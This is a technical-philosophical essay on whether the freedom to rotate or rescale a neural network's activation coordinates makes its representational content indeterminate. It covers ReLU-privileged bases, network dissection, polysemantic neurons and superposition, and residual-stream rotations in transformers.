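# Does freedom of coordinates in a neural network make its content indeterminate?

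## Coordinates, content and two ways of being undetermined

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value for a given input. Those values depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that govern how strongly one layer affects the next. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Researchers who look inside trained networks often say that a certain pattern in a language model represents something, such as a colour or the date of an event. The content of a representation is what it is about, and philosophers have long disagreed over what gives an internal state its content.

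In many layers of a neural network, an engineer can express the activations in a different set of axes and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the network still gives the same output for every input. Some people conclude from this freedom, or from the related finding that different analyses of one network identify different "features", that the network has no determinate concepts. Whether such an argument works depends on what else it assumes.

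### Vectors, readers and targets

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual geometrical picture of a layer's activity. A layer with *n* units defines a space of *n* dimensions, one for each unit. The list of values the layer produces for one input is an activation vector, which is a point in that space. For a layer with two units, the space is a plane, and the activation vector (0.8, 0.6) is the point 0.8 along the first axis and 0.6 along the second.

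A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers. In the neuron basis, each axis corresponds to one neuron. We can also choose other axes, and the same vector then has different coordinates.

A reader is any later part of the network that responds to the activation vector. The simplest reader multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results, which amounts to measuring how far the vector extends in one direction. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats the features in a network as directions in activation space. Among word vectors, for instance, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a direction for gender.

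Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the two. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the target, as the term is used here, is the thing, property or domain that it represents. A content assignment maps each vehicle to its target.

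A representation's vehicle can be transferred without its target. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, into another, Phi-3. The insertion reproducibly pushed Phi-3's output towards the neighbourhood of the original input, relative to a control. But when Phi-3 generated text freely, the content diverged from that of the source. The researchers claim to have moved a carrier, but do not claim that the two models share a meaning.

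### Turning the axes and changing the label

Take a layer with two neurons that holds the activation vector *h* = (0.8, 0.6) for some photograph. A reader *w* = (1, 0) gives the first coordinate full weight and ignores the second:

*w* · *h* = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8

Suppose that this reading stands for how animal-like the input is.

Now turn everything anticlockwise by 90 degrees. A quarter turn sends any point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), so the vector becomes *h*′ = (−0.6, 0.8) and the reader becomes *w*′ = (0, 1). The reading is

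*w*′ · *h*′ = 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

as before. In practice an engineer would do this by rewriting the weights that feed the layer, so that it produces *h*′ in place of *h*, and the weights that read from it. Both halves are necessary. With the new vector and the old reader the result would be −0.6, and that would be a different network, one that took the same photograph for something rather unlike an animal.

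The trick works for every input and for more than rotations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general rule. If an invertible matrix *A* changes the vector to *h*′ = *Ah*, the reader must change to *w*′ = *A*<sup>−T</sup>*w*, where *A*<sup>−T</sup> is the inverse of *A* with its rows and columns exchanged. The two changes then cancel:

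*w*′<sup>T</sup>*h*′ = *w*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>−1</sup>*Ah* = *w*<sup>T</sup>*h*

For a rotation, *A*<sup>−T</sup> is the same as *A*, which is why one quarter turn served for both vector and reader.

Full-sized language models have this freedom too. They predict the next word by comparing a vector for the context with a vector for each candidate word. According to *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), applying an invertible matrix to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to the context vectors leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

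Coordinate freedom means that a layer's basis and the weights that read it can be changed together without changing the outputs. This freedom is limited because many layers also apply an operation to each neuron separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. That operation would turn (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), making the −0.6 unavailable to any other part of the network that uses it. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something like this makes its axes special.

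The second operation changes only the label on the reading, from "how animal-like the input is" to "how furry the input is", and leaves *h*, *w* and every weight in the network unchanged. Changing the label changes when the network counts as wrong. If the photograph shows a lizard, the same reading of 0.8 is accurate under the first label and mistaken under the second.

Let *c* be the content assignment, so that *c*(*v*) is the target of vehicle *v*. A rotation *R* moves each vehicle *v* to *Rv* but keeps its target, so the new assignment *c*′ satisfies *c*′(*Rv*) = *c*(*v*). The direction that lay along (1, 0) now lies along (0, 1) and still stands for animal-likeness. Relabelling leaves *v* where it is and reshuffles the targets by some permutation *p*, which gives *c*\*(*v*) = *p*(*c*(*v*)).

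It is easy to accidentally switch from one operation to the other by rotating the network and forgetting to move the label. The first neuron of the rotated network carries the old second coordinate with its sign reversed, so it is a mistake to keep calling it the animal neuron. The claim that the first neuron stands for animal-likeness was true of the original network but is false of the rotated one. If the direction that this reader measures stood for animal-likeness in the original network, it still does in the rotated one.

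### When two domains match

How much relabelling is possible depends on how alike the candidate targets are, which mathematics can describe exactly. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have one alarm call for eagles (R1), one for leopards (R2) and one for snakes (R3). Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. We can define a relation on the calls that holds from R1 to R2, from R2 to R3 and from R1 to R3. If we map each call to its predator, the map is one-to-one, and the relation holds between two calls exactly when "higher than" holds between the corresponding predators. A one-to-one map between two domains that preserves a chosen set of relations is called an isomorphism.

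Shea chose height arbitrarily to show how easy such matches are to find. For any pairing of calls with predators, one can construct a relation on the calls that mirrors the predators' relative heights.

An automorphism is an isomorphism from a domain to itself, such as a mirror reflection of a symmetric board. Leaving everything in place is always an automorphism. For the three predators ordered by "higher than", it is the only one, because any other rearrangement puts a lower animal above a higher one. The weaker relation "next to in height" also allows a second automorphism, which swaps eagles and snakes, because leopards are next to both before and after the swap.

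Under a matching "next to" relation, the calls can now be mapped onto the predators in two ways. One is the original map, and the other sends R1 to snakes and R3 to eagles. Of the six one-to-one maps between three calls and three predators, one preserves "higher than", two preserve "next to", and all six are allowed if there is no relation to preserve. In general, any isomorphism followed by an automorphism of the target domain is another isomorphism, which preserves the chosen relations equally well.

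### Facts that are hidden and facts that are missing

"Undetermined" can mean two different things. Suppose an investigator can send photographs to the two-neuron network and see its outputs, but cannot look inside it. The investigator cannot find out whether the layer holds (0.8, 0.6) or (−0.6, 0.8), even though the computer's memory contains one of these pairs and anyone who read the memory would know which. The coordinates are non-identifiable from input and output, meaning that this kind of evidence is not enough to recover them uniquely. Non-identifiability is a limit on what an observer can infer from a particular body of evidence.

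Content is indeterminate when there is no fact about which of several content assignments is right. An observer who knew every weight in the network, its full training history and everything about its surroundings would still find nothing that favored one assignment over the others.

Shea distinguishes the question of what gives a representation its content from the question of how anyone can tell what that content is, and also offers a plausible case of real indeterminacy. A cell in a frog's retina fires when a fly is at a certain place and triggers a snap of the tongue. The cell might represent a fly, in the biologist's sense, or a flying nutritious object. Either description works equally well in explaining how the frog feeds itself, and Shea sees no reason to expect such a simple system to support a distinction between the two. The cell may have both contents, or it may have one definite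 content that human words can't express because they draw finer distinctions, in which case nothing is strictly indeterminate. Shea leaves the choice open and regards the remaining looseness as harmless.

Machine-learning papers use the same vocabulary differently, so readers can easily confuse the two conditions. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if training it again yields the same representations up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if its representations match hidden factors that generated the data. The paper uses "indeterminacy" for the rotation or other linear change that may separate the representations from different training runs, and shows that independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can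 remove much of it. This indeterminacy concerns which vectors a training run produces. The result does not address whether the vectors in any one trained network have a definite target.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) defines a representation as identifiable if it recovers the true generating factors uniquely, up to a stated class of equivalent answers. Under this definition, recovery can fail only if there are true factors to recover.

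Yao and colleagues also distinguish freedom of coordinates from an ambiguity that remains even when the axes are fixed. An analyst can break an activation vector into feature directions with a coefficient for each, and several such breakdowns can reproduce the same vector. For example, the vector (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 of the direction (1, 0) plus 0.6 of the direction (0, 1), but it is also one unit of the single direction (0.8, 0.6).

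### What might fix a target

If "animal-like" is the right label for a state and "furry" is the wrong one, something must make that true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *mind and meaning* lists three main proposals: the state's role in reasoning, its causal or lawful relations to things in the world, and its biological function. A fourth proposal, structural match, matters for neural networks.

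Causal and informational theories base a state's content on what triggers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates their appeal with a photograph of Judy. The photograph looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, so resemblance cannot make it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. But too many things can trigger the same state. If foxes in bad light trigger the state that dogs trigger, these theories must explain why it stands for dogs and not for dogs-or-foxes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and they have no agreed solution. A similar problem arises in neuroscience. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of surface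 texture. If correlation were enough for representation, the cell would plausibly represent all three at once.

On function-based theories, a state's content depends on what the state, or the system that uses it, is for. Proponents usually explain this function by a history of selection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes. For a network, the natural substitute for selection is training. If training kept the direction *w* because it helped sort animals from everything else, then a high reading for a plush toy is an error, even if plush toys reliably produce one.

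On structural theories, a set of vehicles represents a domain partly because relations among the vehicles mirror relations in the domain. Williams warns that if mirroring were enough, almost any structure would count as a representation, and its content would be radically indeterminate. Most theorists therefore require an exploited correspondence, a match that the system uses and that explains its success. In Shea's theory, correlations and structural matches can each fix content, provided they explain how the system performs its tasks.

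Rotating the vector and the reader together changes very little of this. The same photographs still produce the same reading, the later layers use it in the same way, and the distances between activation vectors do not change. A structural theorist would have to be careful about which relations to count, since rotation does not preserve relations such as "both have a large first coordinate".

History is the difficult case. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recall Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a human being, assembled by accident in a lightning strike and with no past. A strict historical theory has trouble granting Swampman any thoughts, and its defenders would need to decide whether a network rotated after training inherits the original's history. It seems natural that it should, since the new weights derive from the old ones by a known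 rule, but defenders have to give a reason from within the theory.

### The form of the inference

An argument from coordinates to content, written out in full, has three lines:

1. **A fact about coordinates.** Rewriting *h* as *h*′ and *w* as *w*′ leaves every output unchanged.
2. **A missing premise.** If a vehicle can change its coordinates in this way, nothing settles what it stands for.
3. **A conclusion about content.** No fact settles whether the direction stands for animal-likeness.

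People who find the argument persuasive seldom state the second line, and the two-neuron network already gives a reason to doubt it. The rotation changed the vehicle's coordinates, but the vehicle kept the same target. To infer indeterminacy, we would need a reason to think that the target depends on the coordinates themselves, and none of the theories just sketched gives one. Arguments for indeterminacy based on other facts about networks need other premises, some of which are harder to dismiss.

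Weaker conclusions can follow without such a premise. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined a common procedure for deciding how many dimensions of a layer's activity stand out from noise. The procedure shuffles the values within each coordinate and compares the result with the original data. In one test, Karasan rotated the layers of five language models without changing what the models compute, and the procedure selected a different number of dimensions in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. Karasan concludes that such a count can reflect the choice of axes and so may fail to describe the model. This conclusion is about the measurement, not the layer's content.

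Landau and Keren reach a similarly limited conclusion. Different networks often arrange the same inputs in similar patterns, but they argue that this similarity does not by itself warrant conclusions about what the networks represent. They describe a gap in the evidence that a better account of function and use might fill.

Two assignments of content to the vervet calls fit the "next to" relation equally well. The content would be indeterminate if nothing else bore on what the calls mean, but for vervets something else does. R1 correlates with eagles and R3 with snakes, and Shea notes that the monkeys rely on those correlations to take the right kind of cover, without comparing one call with another. A more promising case for indeterminacy would be a system that used only the "next to" relation and had no such link to tell one end of the row from the other, because the two assignments would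 then be equally good.

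## Neurons compared with random directions

To find out what a neuron represents, early interpretability researchers collected the inputs that activated it most and looked for what they had in common. If the inputs all showed dogs, they called the neuron a dog detector. In 2013, researchers applied the same method to random directions in activation space, and it seemed to work just as well. Later experiments cast doubt on this finding. Even if random directions do look as meaningful as neurons, it doesn't follow that the network's concepts belong to nothing in particular, unless we also assume that a concept must belong to one neuron or to nothing.

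### Two arguments against reading single neurons

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote φ(*x*) for a layer's activation vector for an image *x*. The activation of neuron *i* is then φ(*x*) · *e<sub>i</sub>*, where *e<sub>i</sub>* has a 1 in place *i* and zeros elsewhere. They looked for the images with the largest activation in a set that was not used to train the network. Then they repeated the search with a random vector *v* in place of *e<sub>i</sub>*.

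They did this for a network that recognises handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs. In the digit network, one neuron picked out digits with a round stroke at the lower end, and one random direction picked out digits with a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. The researchers compared the top-scoring images by eye and found that the images in each set shared recognisable properties, whether a neuron or a random direction had picked them out.

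They concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and suggested that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the semantic information in a network's high layers. They were proposing where the information is, and assumed that there is some. They also acknowledged that their method is limited, because the images that score highest in a direction show little about how the layer treats all the others.

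The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a similar view of single neurons by starting from the rotation problem of factor models. Suppose a psychologist gives people ten tests and explains their scores by two hidden factors, verbal and spatial ability. The psychologist can rotate the two factors into a pair of mixtures, adjust how much each test depends on each mixture, and predict exactly the same pattern of scores. The psychologist therefore can't tell from the scores which pair of factors is real.

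In *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), Shalizi draws the parallel with a network that has no neuron-wise functions. The coordinate freedom described earlier is complete in such a network, because any invertible matrix can change the middle layer and its inverse in the next layer's weights cancels the change. Shalizi expects something similar in ordinary networks, but calls this a hunch.

Shalizi argues that if networks do have the rotation problem, that is a good reason not to read specific features into specific units. Unit 37 might represent Nonna Anna's face in one network while no single unit does in an equivalent network, so it would be luck that the face ended up in one unit. Shalizi prefers the older idea of a distributed representation, in which many units together represent a feature. Even if this argument is right, the equivalent network could still represent Nonna Anna, and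 there could still be a fact about whose face it represents.

### What ReLU does to the axes

ReLU is the neuron-by-neuron operation, mentioned earlier, that replaces negative values with zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

If two photographs give a pair of neurons the values (1, −1) and (1, −2), ReLU turns both into (1, 0), so the later layers receive the same vector. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees before ReLU changes the values to roughly (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71). ReLU then turns these into (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0), so the later layers receive different vectors.

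To restore the original network, the next layer's weights would have to send both of these vectors back to (1, 0). No choice of weights can do this, because (2.12, 0) is one and a half times (1.41, 0), so any matrix that sends (1.41, 0) to (1, 0) sends (2.12, 0) to (1.5, 0).

Some changes of coordinates still leave the output unchanged with ReLU. We can swap the two neurons if we also swap their outgoing weights. We can also multiply a neuron's value by 3 if we divide its outgoing weights by 3, because ReLU(3*z*) = 3 ReLU(*z*). A negative multiplier doesn't work, since ReLU(−*z*) is positive only when *z* is negative, where ReLU(*z*) is 0.

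In general, a change of basis *A* before ReLU is harmless if some invertible matrix *B* satisfies

ReLU(*Az*) = *B* ReLU(*z*) for every *z*,

since the next layer can then undo *B*. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that any such *A* is a reordering of the neurons combined with a separate rescaling of each one. For ReLU the rescaling factors must be positive, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the restriction to reordering and rescaling also holds for GELU and sigmoid, two other common neuron-wise functions.

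Shalizi guessed that the equivalent weights would form many copies of one continuous set. Reordering and positive rescaling do produce such a family, but they never mix two neurons. Nonna Anna's face can move from unit 37 to unit 112 and its activation can triple, but a single unit still represents it. Shalizi lists the paper by Godfrey and colleagues in his notes and writes that its remarks on interpretation sound "exactly backwards", but adds that the findings call for a rethink.

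The theorem doesn't fully answer Shalizi's worry, because it covers only changes that work for every possible set of neuron values, and a particular network may use only some of those sets. If two neurons never receive a negative value, ReLU does nothing to them, and the next layer can undo any rotation small enough to keep their values positive. A network with extra neurons can also split one neuron's work among several. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different numbers of neurons devoted to Nonna Anna.

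An analyst can also rotate the activation vector after the ReLU and have the next layer reverse the rotation before applying its weights. The network's outputs stay the same, but the rotated numbers are no longer the values of ReLU neurons. This rewrites the vector without producing another network of the same architecture.

ReLU thus makes the neuron basis privileged. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that they often don't. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether neurons are more meaningful than random directions.

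### Rotating trained networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the units that detect concepts instead of judging units by eye. They collected images in which people had marked the areas showing each of more than a thousand concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. For each unit of a network, they compared the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent with the marked areas. The score for each concept was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if that score exceeded 0.04.

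They applied this to a layer of 256 units in a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes, then rotated the layer's activations at random and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the rotation would have changed which concepts the units matched but left the total about the same.

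The rotated layer carried the same information, because a later layer could reverse the rotation. Bau and colleagues conclude that the interpretability of a layer's units is separate from the layer's ability to tell images apart. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), they report that for most concepts the best single unit also beat the best direction from the rotated basis.

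The threshold of 0.04 is low, and a unit that responds to a concept missing from the list scores nothing. However, Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold did not change the ranking of networks. Their test also covered far more of each unit's behaviour than the handful of images that Szegedy and colleagues examined. If a layer puts similar images close together, the images furthest along almost any direction will tend to be similar, which may be why the random directions in 2013 looked so interpretable.

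In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether training could make up for a rotation. They used a small image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. They randomly rotated the values in its first layer before the neuron-wise function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on.

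Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy. The drop grew with depth and was comparable to the drop from leaving the frozen layers untrained. This agrees with the calculation for ReLU, in which later layers cannot recover values the network needs once the function has discarded them.

Brown and colleagues also found that networks that start from different random weights do not develop the same set of neurons. More than one basis works for a network, though not every basis does. If Nonna Anna has her own neuron in one network and shares several neurons with other things in another, the two networks differ, but each can still represent her in a definite way.

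Training also contributes to the privilege of the neuron axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared pairs of Pythia language models that differed in random seed and the order of training data. It measured how much better the models' axes matched than randomly rotated ones did, at 29 points in training and for five model sizes. Before training, this advantage averaged 0.003, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens of text, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint.

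### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

Even if neurons are better than random directions, they may not be good units for understanding a network, because some respond to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous of these polysemantic neurons, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as its own direction. These directions would overlap slightly, causing a tolerable amount of interference, and a single neuron would take part in many features.

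By 2023 this was the prevailing view. Anthropic (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that learn a new list of features from the activations of the first. Features can be spread across many neurons even when a network has a privileged basis. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found that nearly all of one autoencoder's features had a non-random relation to the neuron axes, although most of them involved many neurons.

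Several studies in 2026 have reopened the question for language models. The neurons of a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, are in blocks called MLPs. Each block applies a function to each neuron separately, then uses a matrix to convert the neurons' activations into an output vector, which it adds to a running total called the residual stream. No such function acts directly on the coordinates of that output.

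Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used this difference to test the value of privileged axes. They looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B follows "The parents" with "are" or "is". To test a circuit, they fixed all units outside it at their average activations and checked that the model still preferred the right verb. They also fixed only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

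Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, a circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, so neuron circuits needed about as few units as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons have this advantage because the MLP applies a function to each neuron separately. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the output vector comes after another matrix and has a different number of coordinates. But it does show that the output vector, where earlier researchers had looked for neuron circuits, was a poor place to look.

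In a second case study, the model had to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small groups of neurons corresponded to intermediate steps, such as identifying the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and disputed the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of the original polysemantic neurons, and presented the essay as a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called them its poles. About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

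The essay attributes much of the apparent disorder to growth during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected several unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but no extra neurons or data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent were after retraining.

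Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the analyst ignores it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises broader objections from other researchers, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the larger picture. Cammarata grants that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

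In November, Goodfire published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token of text to a few specialised MLPs, called experts. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which neurons caused them and which later parts of the model used them. Most neurons had only one such group, or had one that mattered far more than the rest.

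AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That task is fairly easy, so the researchers' second test is more demanding. They replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

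These figures alone do not show that neurons are better than random directions. A random direction mixes small contributions from thousands of neurons, so its readings should be less sparse almost by construction. A harder test is to compare how many distinct roles a random direction and a neuron each have in the computation. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of those roles.

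Published criticism has focused on how far the sparsity result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original measurement had excluded one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model that Goodfire tested keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

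testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Both criticisms bear on whether people could understand a whole model by reading its neurons. A model that needs 286,000 neurons for one token may be very hard to follow even if every one of them has a clear job.

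In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, interpreted neurons by what they add to the residual stream rather than by what activates them. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel's author. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", because the program is called John the Ripper.

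In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but thinks superposition among MLP neurons would cause too much interference.

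### A concept without a neuron of its own

On present evidence, neurons in many networks are more meaningful units than random directions. Even if random directions were as meaningful as neurons in every layer of every network, it would not follow that concepts belong to nothing, unless a concept that doesn't belong to a single neuron must belong to nothing.

Imagine a layer in which one neuron responds to cats and cars and another responds to cars and lorries. A photograph of a cat gives (0.9, 0.1), a car gives (0.9, 0.9) and a lorry gives (0.1, 0.9). A later neuron reads the layer with the weights (1, −1):

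- cat: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
- car: 0.9 − 0.9 = 0
- lorry: 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8

Neither neuron is active only for cats, but the cat photograph is the only one of the three that gives a high reading. If a raccoon also produces (0.9, 0.1), the reading is 0.8 and the network has misclassified the raccoon as a cat, which is as definite an error as a dedicated cat neuron could make.

The theories of content from the previous section apply to this direction just as they would to a neuron, because none of them requires the state to be the activity of a single unit. Cats reliably cause a high reading. Training may have kept the weights (1, −1) because they helped the network recognise cats, and later layers may use the reading for that purpose.

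The premise also conflicts with the idea that makes it tempting, which is that the neuron axes are arbitrary. If they were, an engineer could choose new axes with one along (1, −1), and "cat" would then have its own coordinate. The premise would imply that the network gained a concept because someone rewrote its numbers in new coordinates. Anyone who thinks the axes are arbitrary should therefore be especially reluctant to make content depend on them.

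The later neuron's weights determine which direction it measures. This answers a reply that a defender of the inference might make, that there are now too many candidates because a layer has infinitely many directions and one tilted slightly away from (1, −1) would pick out almost the same photographs. A direction may look meaningful to an observer even though no later neuron measures it. In a well-known InceptionV1 circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons, but Cammarata objects that no later neuron measures that combination.

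Real networks have many downstream components that read the same activations with slightly different weights, so it may be vague exactly which direction is the vehicle for cats. That vagueness is about the vehicle's boundaries, and all the candidate directions may still stand for cats.

Neuroscientists have long worked with representations of this kind, called population codes, in which a group of cells together represents a quantity that no single cell is enough to recover. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers have found or proposed such codes in many parts of the brain, especially the motor cortex, which controls movement. A simple example in an artificial network is the gender direction among word vectors, which is meaningful even though no axis in that space is special.

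Researchers can also identify and manipulate a concept without first finding a neuron for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a technique that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They then measured and intervened on the corresponding internal representations.

Polysemantic neurons raise a separate question about content, a version of the disjunction problem, which arises even when everyone agrees on the axes. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars in InceptionV1 detects a V shape that both have in common. The neuron might stand for that shape, for the category "cat or car", or for cats on some occasions and cars on others. Researchers could show the network V shapes that belong to neither and study what later layers do with the neuron's activation.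 These two kinds of evidence may conflict. The "John" neuron, for example, has varied causes but always the same effect, so a theory that bases content on causes and one that bases it on use could disagree about what it represents.

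## Rotating or stretching a layer without changing the output

Neuron-wise functions such as ReLU rule out most changes of basis inside an MLP. No such function acts directly on the residual stream, the running total to which a transformer's blocks add their outputs. An engineer can rotate the whole stream in any way without changing what the model computes, and people who compress language models do this routinely. This freedom is real, but an argument that it makes the model's content indeterminate still needs a premise connecting the freedom to content.

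### How a rotation passes through a transformer

A transformer looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. A series of blocks then updates the stream. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, while MLP blocks work on each position separately. Both kinds normalise a copy of the stream, multiply it by an input matrix, apply a nonlinear operation, multiply the result by an output matrix and add the product to the stream. After the last block, a matrix called the head turns the normalised stream into a score for every possible next token.

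If *x* is the stream, *N* the normalisation and *σ* the nonlinear operation, the stream after one block is

*x* + *W*<sub>out</sub> *σ*(*W*<sub>in</sub> *N*(*x*))

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any orthogonal matrix *R* can act on the stream without changing the model's output. An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and its transpose reverses it, so *R*<sup>T</sup>*R* is the identity. The proof follows the stream through the model:

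1. Multiply every embedding vector by *R*. The stream now starts as *Rx* instead of *x*.
2. The normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Rotation does not change length, so *N*(*Rx*) = *R N*(*x*).
3. Replace *W*<sub>in</sub> with *W*<sub>in</sub>*R*<sup>T</sup>. The block then computes *W*<sub>in</sub>*R*<sup>T</sup>*R N*(*x*) = *W*<sub>in</sub>*N*(*x*), which is what it computed before.
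4. The nonlinear operation gives the same result as before. Replace *W*<sub>out</sub> with *RW*<sub>out</sub>, so that the block's contribution changes from *y* to *Ry*.
5. The new stream is *Rx* + *Ry* = *R*(*x* + *y*). This is the old stream, rotated, so steps 2 to 5 work for the next block too.
6. Replace *W*<sub>head</sub> with *W*<sub>head</sub>*R*<sup>T</sup>. The final scores are the same as before.

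Because of step 3, every neuron and every attention score has the same value in both versions of the model. Only the vectors that pass between blocks have new coordinates.

Step 2 depends on the kind of normalisation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which rotation does not change. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale weight, and that result depends on the axes. With weights of 1 and 3, scaling turns the vector (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 1.8), and a quarter turn then gives (−1.8, 0.8). Turning first and then scaling gives (−0.6, 2.4) instead.

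We can fix this by absorbing the scale weights into the next input matrix before rotating anything. If *α* is the list of scale weights, we replace *W*<sub>in</sub> with *W*<sub>in</sub>diag(*α*), which leaves RMSNorm with no scale weights.

LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction along which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by building the subtraction into the embedding and output matrices. Everything that enters the stream then has a mean of zero, so the normalisation no longer needs to subtract the mean.

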